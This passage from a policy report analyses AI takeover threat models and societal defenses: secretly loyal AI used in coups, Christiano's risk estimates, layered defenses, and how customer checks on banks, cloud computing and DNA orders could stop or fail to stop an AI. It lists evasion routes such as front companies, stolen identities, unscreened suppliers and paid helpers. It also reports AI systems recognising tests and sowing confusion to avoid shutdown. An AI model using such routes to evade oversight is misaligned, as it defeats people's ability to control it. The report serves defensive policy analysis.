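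Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways in which AI could remove the need for human helpers. In the most open one, a head of state or chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of to the law. In the second, a developer or an intruder trains a system to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone, and the system may pass this secret loyalty to the successors it helps build. In the third, a few people at the leading company plan strategy, hack into other organizations or design weapons using AI that nobody else has.

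A coup could then proceed in several ways. With secretly loyal AI, for example, it might take these steps:

1. Someone gives an AI system a hidden loyalty during training.
2. The armed forces buy the system because it performs well and passes the usual tests.
3. It gradually takes over work that soldiers and officers used to do, until the human forces are too weak to resist it.
4. At a signal, it stops obeying the legal chain of command and seizes the government.

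An elected leader might not need secrecy, because they could use AI loyal to them to weaken opponents, courts and the press through a series of steps that each looked legal, or at least arguably legal. The leaders of an AI company could instead build their own military strength, if their systems were far enough ahead at designing weapons and running factories.

The proposed safeguards address each source of danger. Developers and governments would agree on rules requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and military systems would have to obey the law rather than an individual. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, and strong security would keep anyone from inserting them. To prevent exclusive access, companies would share their most powerful capabilities with several parties, such as other branches of government, so that no small group gets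 far ahead of everyone who could check it.

These safeguards depend on people being willing to impose them before they are needed, because a leader who already commands a loyal automated army can repeal them. Audits for secret loyalties could also fail, since the auditors may not know what signal to test for and a system could behave normally in every case they think of. But a good audit would also be useful against AI takeover. A method that exposes a system secretly serving a general has a fair chance of exposing one secretly serving its own aims, because the two are hard to detect for much the same reasons.

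Sharing capabilities is less clearly helpful against takeover. Davidson and his co-authors want enough parties to have access that they can restrain each other, which doesn't require releasing models to everyone. Open release would go further toward breaking a monopoly, but more people could then lose control of a dangerous system.

### Would existing powers stop a rogue AI?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher joining the Harvard Kennedy School as a professor of public policy, accepts parts of both arguments. In a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent but said he worried more about the companies and countries that control powerful AI than about the AI systems. He likened those organizations to superintelligent optimizers because they already pursue their goals with far more resources than any person has.

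Casper does not rule out a rogue AI that hacks into everything and takes over the world, but he thinks it would come from someone who ignored known precautions, for instance with an openly released model, rather than from a careful company using the best safeguards. He cites several failures at AI companies in 2025, such as a dangerously flattering version of ChatGPT. By the end of 2023, researchers already understood the causes of these failures well enough to prevent them.

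Casper's best example concerns image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with strong safeguards, and he has found no sign that any online community regularly used it to make fake sexual images of real people. Four months later, another developer openly released Stable Diffusion, a similar system trained on data that included pornography. Tools for making such images then spread widely, despite the safeguards on OpenAI's system. The same reasoning counts against plans that depend on the most responsible company reaching superintelligence first, unless that company could also stop the next one.

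Casper therefore compares AI safety to crime, which societies keep down but never eliminate. He wants higher taxes on AI companies, legal liability for the harm they cause and other checks on their power, and he would welcome a treaty to slow development. He opposes research on making superhuman AI obey its creators because he thinks such research would encourage companies to build more superhuman AI. This argument is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines lead people to burn more coal overall.

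Casper and Shapira agree on much policy, including a pause. They disagree mainly about whether humanity would get to try again after a serious failure. Casper expects the world to be fairly forgiving, and he accepted Shapira's description of him as doubting that even a data center from a century in the future would be overwhelmingly powerful. Shapira expects that humanity would not get another chance after its first failure with a superintelligence.

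Treating AI like crime works only if each failure is survivable. Suppose 20 serious incidents happen over the coming decades, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of causing permanent loss of control. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If the chance per incident is 10 percent, the total rises to about 88 percent. Better laws after each incident could lower the risk from later ones, but more capable AI could raise it.

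The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman shares Casper's optimism about second chances. In a later debate, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira objected that he could not see anyone at the AI companies with a big red button to press. Korman answered that if a company could no longer stop its AI, the US president could order drone strikes. Governments could destroy a data center by force, but officials would have to recognize the danger, know where the AI was running and agree to act before it had copied itself elsewhere or won their trust.

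### What societal defenses are worth

Neither gradual disempowerment nor a coup by humans is an AI takeover as defined here, because no AI seizes power for itself. But both could still deprive most people of control over the future, so any decision about how much to spend on institutions should account for them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over some period the chance of a sudden technical takeover is 10 percent, the chance of an AI-enabled coup is 5 percent, and the chance of lasting gradual disempowerment is 10 percent. If we assume for simplicity that at most one of these happens, the total risk is 25 percent. If stronger institutions halve the chances of a coup and of gradual disempowerment but have no effect on a technical takeover, the total falls to 10 + 2.5 + 5 = 17.5 percent. That reduction could justify a large budget for strengthening institutions, even if Yudkowsky is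 right that a superintelligence would bypass every court and parliament.

The result depends on which societal measures a government chooses. Audits, independent courts and protection for whistleblowers are unlikely to make a technical takeover easier, but releasing the most capable models to everyone might. If wider access raised the chance of a technical takeover from 10 to 15 percent, the total risk would be 22.5 percent, and two thirds of the benefit would be lost.

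This argument needs different evidence from the claim that societal defenses stop a takeover. Institutions are worth strengthening if coups and gradual disempowerment are real dangers and checks on power reduce them. To show that institutions would also stop a hostile AI, someone would have to show that the AI still needed people's cooperation at a step that institutions protect. Unless that is shown, the 10 percent risk of a technical takeover remains, and a government has to reduce it by other means.

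## The case for every layer, because the routes mix

A government that cannot tell which route an AI would take could try to guard all of them. Researchers who lean toward this approach expect an AI to use whatever works. It might bribe a technician if that were easier than hacking a lock, and hack the lock if the technician refused. Because its plan could switch between politics and technology many times, these researchers want some protection at every stage.

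Paul Christiano gave the most prominent recent account of such an attacker in the Hinton Lectures, in Toronto from November 9 to 11, 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, and led safety work at the US government's main AI body from 2024 to 2026. He joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in September but spoke only for himself in the lectures. The lecture text, which he published with Wiblin, defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, while anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition, like this report's, doesn't require any deaths.

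### An attacker with several means

Christiano's second lecture covers the advantages AIs could have over humanity in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* reports that he said current systems are already good at complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments. Stronger ones could also run manipulation campaigns, create new weapons, and take control of robots and other infrastructure.

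These abilities can support one another. For example, an AI could break into a ministry's email, learn which officials are in debt, and pay one of them to approve a contract for an automated factory that builds drones. A bank's identity check, an audit of the contract and a defense against drones would each obstruct a different part of the plan, but probably no single agency would be responsible for all three.

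The number of AI systems matters as well as their skill. Christiano said that, judging by progress since 2018, the world could within four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) makes a similar argument without assuming superhuman ability. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies could earn money, recruit human allies and gather equipment at the same time, and would have little reason to limit themselves to one route.

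In 2023 another researcher, Carl Shulman, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast how people could reason about such an opponent without knowing which software flaw it would exploit or the DNA sequence of a new bioweapon. They know how innovation in those fields tends to go and how human power politics works, so they can list the channels open to an AI, such as hacking, controlling robots and bargaining with human factions, and ask how effective each would be. Shulman treats the skill of effective human politicians as a lower bound on what the AI could do.

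This gives defenders something to plan against, which Yudkowsky doubts they can have. However, knowing the attacker's minimum skill only establishes the minimum defenses people need. Safeguards that could stop an AI as persuasive as a gifted politician might still fail against a more persuasive one.

### Why shutting it down could be hard

Christiano expects an AI to use politics even while people are trying to switch it off. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that it could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government took dramatic action to regain control, the AI could create so much confusion that a person on the street would not know whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing AI.

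Creating this confusion would be much easier than winning an election, because the AI would need only enough doubt to keep officials arguing while it carried out the technical part of its plan. An attack that relies mainly on hacking or weapons could therefore include a social step. Epistemic security would help protect the decision to shut the AI down, for example through government messages that people can authenticate and an agreed procedure for declaring an emergency. The procedure would need independent checks, since a leader could falsely blame an AI as a pretext for seizing power.

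Officials might also lack clear evidence because, as Christiano points out, AI systems can recognize tests and adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want. Even officials who saw the danger might hesitate to switch off their own systems while rivals kept using theirs.

There might be little time to resolve any of this. Christiano describes one scenario in which AI goes from having relatively moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months. He worries that even now "our brakes are not good enough."

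Losing control of some AI agents would not necessarily lead to a takeover, though. Christiano thinks an incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could be hard for humanity to recover from if it involved a far more capable model. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects many people disagree with him on this point. thezvi finds it plausible that such an incident could escalate but lists several ways it might not. An AI that cheated to get a reward might stop seeking more control once it had the reward, or it might decide that going further was too risky. People might also notice before the damage became irreversible. Any of these could end an incident, but people can't count on any of them as a defense.

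### Christiano's probabilities

In September, Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He gave further estimates in the lectures and in an interview with Patel a week later (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
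| November 9 | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 16 | AI takeover within one year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 16 | Superintelligence within one year, if development does not slow | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |

Christiano says these numbers express subjective beliefs, since no model or comparable past event could be used to produce better ones. The change in the one-year estimate may be smaller than it looks, because the November wording is loose and 4 percent is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent in terms of ratios.

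The evidence is clearer that he has become more worried about speed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50 percent to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data. One reason was that he thought AI had made more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade. He also cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about 10 hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2 percent of them acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40 percent.

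These results show that AI is getting better at valuable work, but they don't directly measure whether it could overpower a government. Outsiders can't check some of the other evidence. Three researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data. According to Infobae, they reached a conclusion similar to Christiano's but could not publish the results.

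The estimates affect which defenses to choose, because some take much longer to build. In September Christiano estimated a 15% risk over three years, with 11 of those percentage points falling after the first year, so a defense that took a year to install could still have helped against most of the risk. But if superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, a program to clean the air in every public building might well be too late. Measures that a few companies or agencies could take within weeks or months are a better choice if timelines are short.

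### What Christiano would do first

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Christiano calls it "the obvious top priority" to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. The answer would show which defenses people still had time to build, though it would not itself block any route to takeover.

Christiano also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He says the intruders reached internal messages or shared code and could have extracted most of the companies' work on algorithms. He estimates that fixing this would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve.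 He admits few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

Christiano reasons that a company can safely slow down only if its rivals cannot take what it has already built. Suppose an American company makes a breakthrough, sees signs that its AI is escaping control, and wants to stop. If a rival country has already stolen the method, stopping means letting that country continue alone. He considers this one of the most likely ways to end up in an extremely bad situation. Good security therefore preserves the option to stop, whichever route the AI might take.

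According to thezvi's commentary, however, it seems impossible to protect a model from a state's spies once it is running on several companies' clouds and a large share of the world's AI chips. Companies have at least some chance of protecting a model they use only internally. Better security would therefore be most useful for protecting algorithms and models that a company has not yet released.

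Christiano would go further than pausing work on algorithms. According to Gibbs, Christiano wants development to slow immediately, until people are able to slow it later, which means "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models". The third lecture also calls for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

These priorities are surprisingly narrow, given that Christiano expects an AI to use hacking, politics, robots and new weapons. Most of the priorities apply to AI companies, before an AI could choose a route. Christiano is close to Yudkowsky here, but he doesn't need to assume that every later defense would fail. His priorities make sense if stopping an attack late could require several defenses to work at once, while slowing development requires agreement among a few companies and governments. That agreement is also a societal defense, and competition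 makes it difficult. Christiano warns of a "race to the bottom" in which each company continues because it expects the others to.

### A layered plan and how it could break

Otto and SammyDMartin describe a broader plan. It has three parts:

- defenses for particular domains, which cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure
- AI safety and policy measures, such as checking an AI's goals and monitoring its behavior
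- decision support, meaning tools that help people make better choices

They also sort measures by when they apply and what kind of AI they need. Some work before an unsafe AI first acts on its goals, and others work afterwards. Some need no AI, some need AI too weak to take over, and some need an AI that is strong enough to take over but reliably does what its owners intend. This helps show which parts of the plan are available now. A law against training certain models could come into force without any AI, but before developers can use a guard AI that matches the strongest attacker, they must learn to control such a system.

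The plan follows the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, also called defense in depth. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that the model fails if victory in a single domain is enough for a takeover. In their example, an AI escapes from its training environment, convinces a human to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire it again unless people obey. Excellent air filters and well-protected elections would be irrelevant to this attack.

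The objection is serious, but the example is less of a single-domain attack than it appears. The AI has to get past the developer's security, a human's judgment and the weapon's controls, and then people have to give in to the threat. Defenders could add layers at each of these points. They should count the layers along each possible attack instead of adding up a country's defenses, because a country with ten defenses could still have only one between an AI and its most dangerous weapons.

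The law could also leave gaps between the layers. A defensive AI has to stay within its owner's legal powers. A security company's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' systems, a police AI can act only on its own state's territory, and an army's AI typically cannot act against the state's own citizens. A hostile AI could break into servers in any country and use stolen money to hire people. Defenders have the advantage of being able to raise money, hire staff and get help from the authorities openly, but they would need to agree in advance on who acts when an attack crosses a border.

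Seth Herd, who commented on the post, thinks such defenses could work against human-level AI but not against a superintelligence that strategizes and innovates far better than people. He expects them to improve safety for months to years, which he thinks could still be crucial. If he is right, the combined value of the defenses depends on how people use that time.

### Resilience as official policy

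Official bodies have adopted much of this idea under the name of resilience. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, devotes section 3.5 to resilience, which it defines as society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from AI. According to the report, safeguards on AI systems can be expected to miss some incidents. Its examples of further protection include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. It also finds that efforts are uneven, with little evidence of how well they work.

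The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists from several countries first agreed on in 2025, explicitly uses defense in depth. It divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. The third area includes research on societal resilience. But the list only names topics to research, which is still far from a working defense.

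Governments and foundations have also begun to pay for resilience. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from problems such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Both examples fall under societal and cyber defense. Grants of this size can fund studies but not new equipment across a country.

The OpenAI Foundation's commitment is much larger. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) puts it at $25 billion for "societal resilience in the age of AI". In October 2025 the Foundation announced $25 billion to be shared between health and AI resilience. If this is the same money, resilience will receive only part of it. The total also isn't broken down into societal, biological, cyber and compute defenses, which would each help against different attacks.

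Woollaston gathered views from more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on what "AI resilience" means. To a backup team, it means restoring a system after an AI agent deletes or corrupts something. To a security team, it means treating each agent as a new kind of identity, and to a governance team, it means providing proof for regulators. All of these could be useful to a business, but a company with excellent backups might still do nothing to stop an AI from buying laboratory supplies.

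### Does "every layer" give a ranking?

The main objection to defending every layer is that it doesn't help a government decide where to spend its next dollar. Supporters of almost any project can claim that it strengthens some layer, and funding one project leaves less for the others.

The objection becomes stronger once we specify how the routes mix. An AI might need several abilities for one plan, or it might have several plans that each need only one. Suppose it has an independent 0.8 chance of succeeding at each of hacking, persuasion and building weapons. If its plan needs all three, it succeeds with probability 0.51, and halving its chance at any one halves the risk. If any one of the three is enough, it succeeds with probability 0.99. Halving its chance at one then lowers the risk only to 0.98, and halving all three lowers it only to 0.78.

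If the AI needs every ability, a government can concentrate on whichever is easiest to block, but if any one is enough, the government has to block all of them very well. Christiano's list of advantages doesn't show which is the case. The answer probably changes as AI improves, since a weaker system would need to combine abilities that a stronger one could use alone.

The best reply is that defenders can rank measures by timing without knowing which route an AI would take. Measures that keep other options open, such as protecting algorithms from theft, should come first. Others take years, such as refitting buildings or stocking spare equipment for power grids, so a government that may need them has to start early. It can then spend additional money on layers where improvements are still cheap, especially where one measure obstructs several plans. Under this approach, every layer gets some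 defense, but not necessarily the same amount of money.

This reply depends on knowing roughly how much time is left. If dangerous systems are six months away, lab security and a slowdown deserve nearly all the effort, while five years would leave time for much of the physical protection too. But AI companies hold much of the evidence that would distinguish these cases, so a government would need access to it before ranking its defenses by timing.

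## Do identity and supplier checks also block the engineering route?

Customer checks are most valuable if they guard the supply step that both routes share in the route model. But a technical takeover includes that step only if the AI has to buy, rent or order things from people who could refuse.

### What a technical attack would need

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study from the think tank RAND, examined whether an AI that wanted to kill every human could succeed with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the team's conclusion that such an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability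 to carry on without people.

The list includes persuasion even though all three cases look technical. In the biological case, the AI would need human assistance or generally capable robots to do the physical work, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Until such robots exist, this kind of attack would take a mixed route that depends on both technology and human help.

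The three cases differ in how much the AI would have to buy. RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because even detonating all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. Customer checks would do almost nothing to stop an AI from starting a nuclear war, because it would not buy warheads. It would act through a government that had put AI in its nuclear decision-making, create false warnings, or break into military networks.

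The researchers could not rule out extinction by pathogens. An AI attempting it would first have to acquire materials, probably from sellers.

Heating the climate would take a few hundred megatons of industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. To make 300 megatons in ten years, an AI would have to produce about 82,000 tonnes a day. Suppliers, shippers and inspectors would notice production on that scale unless somebody had convinced them it was legitimate. RAND considered heating the climate this way a true extinction threat but could not say how an AI would bring it about.

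An AI could take over without killing everyone, so it would not have to hunt down isolated survivors. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that criticized the RAND study, adds that an AI already in control could order people to make weapons, give them a false reason, and take its time. Supplier checks therefore have to work before the AI gains control, because afterwards it can decide whom the suppliers serve.

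The engineering route is harder to hide because the AI must be able to keep running without people. An AI that kills the workers who run power stations loses its own electricity, unless it already has enough robots to replace them. Nobody could buy that many robots through one fake company. But an AI might still get them openly, as in *AI 2027*, where the US and Chinese governments both welcome the robot factories.

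### Bank accounts and payments

Banks have the oldest and strictest customer checks. A bank must verify who its customer is, find out who really owns a corporate customer, check risky customers more closely, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious activity. An AI trying to pay contractors from an ordinary bank account therefore needs a real person or registered company to hold the account.

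Criminals face the same obstacle, and most of their money gets through. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, estimated that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2 percent of laundered money. Europol (2016), in *Does Crime Still Pay?*, estimated that authorities in the European Union confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal profits. Both figures are rough because nobody can count hidden money directly. The UN office's best guess for the money available for laundering was 2.7 percent of world GDP, within a range of 2.1 to 4 percent. Even at the bottom of that range, the same seizures would be less than 0.3 percent of the money laundered.

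These estimates do not measure how often an identity check stops a customer, because they leave out people who never try and include money that the authorities noticed but could not legally take. For a takeover attempt, the chance that a payment exposes the plan matters more. Suppose each payment has an independent 1 percent chance of leading investigators to the AI. A plan that needs 10 payments stays hidden about 90 percent of the time, but one that needs 100 does so only about 37 percent of the time. Even a weak check is therefore dangerous to an AI that must pay many people, if someone follows up the reports.

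*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how customers got around American banking rules. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. Others hid behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Banks also largely ignored the reporting rules for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

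Egan and Heim hoped that a federal rule due in January 2024 would make shell companies less useful by requiring firms registered in the United States to name the people who control them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed there, which were most of those the rule had covered.

### Renting computing power

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and an AI that has escaped from its developer might want to rent some. Egan and Heim propose that these companies check large customers much as banks do. A provider would verify a customer's registration, directors and owners, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Rentals are easier to control than chip sales in one respect, because a provider can cut a customer off at any time, while a seller cannot take back a chip it has shipped.

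Egan and Heim are mainly concerned with companies that train powerful models, but a footnote considers an AI that seeks more computing power by itself, like a computer worm. They want providers to confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. However, their suggested threshold would miss most attempts by an AI to get computing power. It starts at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million, and running a finished AI takes far less. An escaped AI that spent $1 million at similar prices would reach only 2 percent of the threshold, and their earliest suggested warning comes at 50 percent. They leave oversight of computing power used to run models for later work.

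A lower threshold would catch more, but it would also burden many ordinary customers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that critics already consider checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. Providers can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected, but contracts and sometimes encryption prevent them from seeing the work itself, so an AI running copies of itself could look like a company running a chatbot.

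In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that, according to the law firm Blank Rome, would require cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and report those that train large models with potential for cyberattacks. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted. Even if the rule were in force, an AI using an American company as its front would not count as a foreign customer.

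The government has since adopted a narrower rule, effective November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, and that a data center's failure to provide enough information is a warning sign the exporter must resolve before shipping.

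This gives cloud companies abroad a reason to build the systems that a broader check would need. But the rule's check is for Chinese ownership, and an AI can hide behind a company from any country. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that issued the rule, had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

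The rule exists because, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently rent them elsewhere, so demand moved to data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The bureau tightened its limits on sales in October 2023 but did not clearly address rentals until three years later. A fast-moving AI could exploit a much shorter gap.

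### Ordering synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can use software to compare each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. Their staff can also verify that the customer is a real institution or researcher with a plausible reason for the order. A false name might get past the customer check, but it doesn't affect the sequence comparison.

*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested how well this software recognizes dangerous proteins that an AI has redesigned. Before a fix, results varied widely between tools, and one missed more than three quarters of the redesigned sequences. After the fix, the tools caught an average of about 97 percent of the sequences most likely to work.

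That is far better than the record against money laundering, but the DNA figure is the share of test sequences that software flagged, whereas the laundering figures cover the whole world, including money that no attentive bank employee ever handled. A comparable figure for DNA would have to count orders to suppliers that do no screening. The improvement also depended on researchers finding a weakness and reporting it to the software's developers, which an AI planning an attack would not do.

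The United States gets DNA suppliers to screen mainly through conditions on research funding. Goemans and colleagues report that the government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but private buyers are not bound by the requirement and can look for a less careful supplier. In August, RAND (2026) listed wider screening of products and customers among nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks.

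RAND distinguishes a lone attacker, who may give up if refused materials, from a well-funded group, which can work around barriers. An AI that can earn or steal money would be more like the well-funded group. For such attackers, RAND puts more weight on detection, especially on combining signs that look harmless separately. If one supplier sells an ordinary reagent and another sells some equipment, only someone who sees both orders would have a reason to ask questions. Combining these signs requires a shared system that no company, agency or country can build alone.

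### Proving that someone is a person

Another kind of check verifies only that the customer is human. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a digital credential that lets people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one, and cryptography keeps websites from linking a person's activities across services. The proposal relies on the fact that AI systems still cannot pass as a person face to face or break modern cryptography.

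The limit of one per person makes these credentials most useful against an AI that needs many accounts. To run 10,000 false accounts that each require a credential, it would have to borrow or steal them from 10,000 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. That requirement could seriously weaken a campaign to fake public support for a candidate. But a laboratory order needs only one credential, and the AI can pay one person to use theirs. The TaskRabbit worker who solved a CAPTCHA for an AI was a real human and would have passed a credential check.

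*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for particular instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. Each identifier would be linked to information about the instance, so a supplier could look up who is responsible for an AI agent, whether it has a safety certificate and whether it has been involved in incidents. After an attack, investigators could trace an order to the agent that placed it and the company that ran it.

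A hostile AI has no reason to carry an honest identifier if it can pose as a human customer. To prevent this, sellers would have to refuse every buyer with neither an agent identifier nor proof of personhood. Even then, the AI could find a person to buy for it, steal an identifier or use the one its owner gave it. Identifiers would help more against an AI that still works for its owner. If a laboratory's purchasing agent started placing strange orders, suppliers could report its identifier and block it everywhere.

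### Fronts, thieves and insiders

Every check on the buyer is weak against human fronts. American rules define a company's real owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25 percent. Suppose an AI persuades someone to found a company and then runs it through emails from a fictitious investor. The founder owns all the shares, has a clean record and may believe the investor is real. A bank that checked every document would find nothing false, so it would have to ask where the money came from. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud providers should also ask this when a customer's funding is unclear.

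An AI with a stolen identity wouldn't need a willing helper, and the same identity might get past a bank, a cloud provider and a DNA supplier. An AI skilled at hacking might skip the purchase. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into outside databases without renting them or proving who they were.

Foreign suppliers create another gap. Egan and Heim warn that strict American rules could push customers toward countries with weaker ones. Banking offers a model for a partial remedy. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and lists the countries that fail to meet them, and its members then treat customers from those countries with extra suspicion. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips, which gives it more leverage over foreign suppliers of computing power than over suppliers of DNA. RAND finds that several of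 its nine biological measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

The hardest case is an AI that already works inside a trusted firm. If a drug company lets an AI manage its purchasing, the AI orders under the name of a real customer with a long record. An AI at a leading AI company may not have to order anything, because the chips it needs are already in its owner's data centers. Egan and Heim suggest extending their scheme to companies' own computing power but leave the details to further research. Checks on the product still work here. DNA screening software can flag a dangerous sequence even when a famous laboratory orders it, and a computing provider can notice that an old customer suddenly uses ten times as many chips.

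### Which checks guard a shared step

A check guards a step shared by the political and engineering routes if both need what it controls and the AI cannot easily get it elsewhere. Both routes need money and computing power, but the political route does not need synthetic DNA.

| Check | Route it mainly guards | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customer checks | Both | A front company with a real owner |
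| Cloud customer checks | Both | Stolen computing power, or the owner's chips |
| DNA order screening | Engineering and mixed | A supplier that does not screen |
| Personhood credentials | Social | One paid helper, if one is enough |
| Agent identifiers | Both, if sellers refuse unmarked agents | Posing as a human |

Even for money and computing power, the second condition often fails. Suppose checks halve the AI's chance of getting supplies from sellers, which lowers the risk in the route model from 0.6 to 0.3. If there is a 0.5 chance that the AI has another source just as good, such as theft or its owner's stock, the risk falls only to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. If that chance is 0.9, it falls only to 0.57.

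Customer checks are therefore most useful against an AI that has escaped with few resources and still has to buy nearly everything. They are much weaker against one that a large company has equipped and trusts, as OpenBrain trusted Agent-5. Then the company itself has to do the checking, for instance by requiring a person to approve any order for hazardous materials or any large new use of chips. This can stop the AI only if that person can recognize a bad request and is willing to refuse it.

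## Can human judgment and human sign-off hold?

Requiring human approval stops an AI only if the approver judges the request well. An AI that needs approval therefore has a reason to influence the approver's judgment. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that leading AI systems are already better than trained professionals at changing people's minds in text conversations.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

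In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that AI-generated content can match human writing in experiments on influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) later reported that AI outperformed expert human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

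In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on scales from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for one side, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or a leading AI model, and nobody told the participants which. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included winners of a four-round online tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

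In the first two experiments, the AI moved attitudes about 14 points further toward its side than the control conversation did, enough to take someone from mild opposition (43) to mild support (57). It beat the debaters by 6.0 points and, in the third experiment, the canvassers by 5.9. Some debaters then practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said at key moments, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

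| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and pace | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

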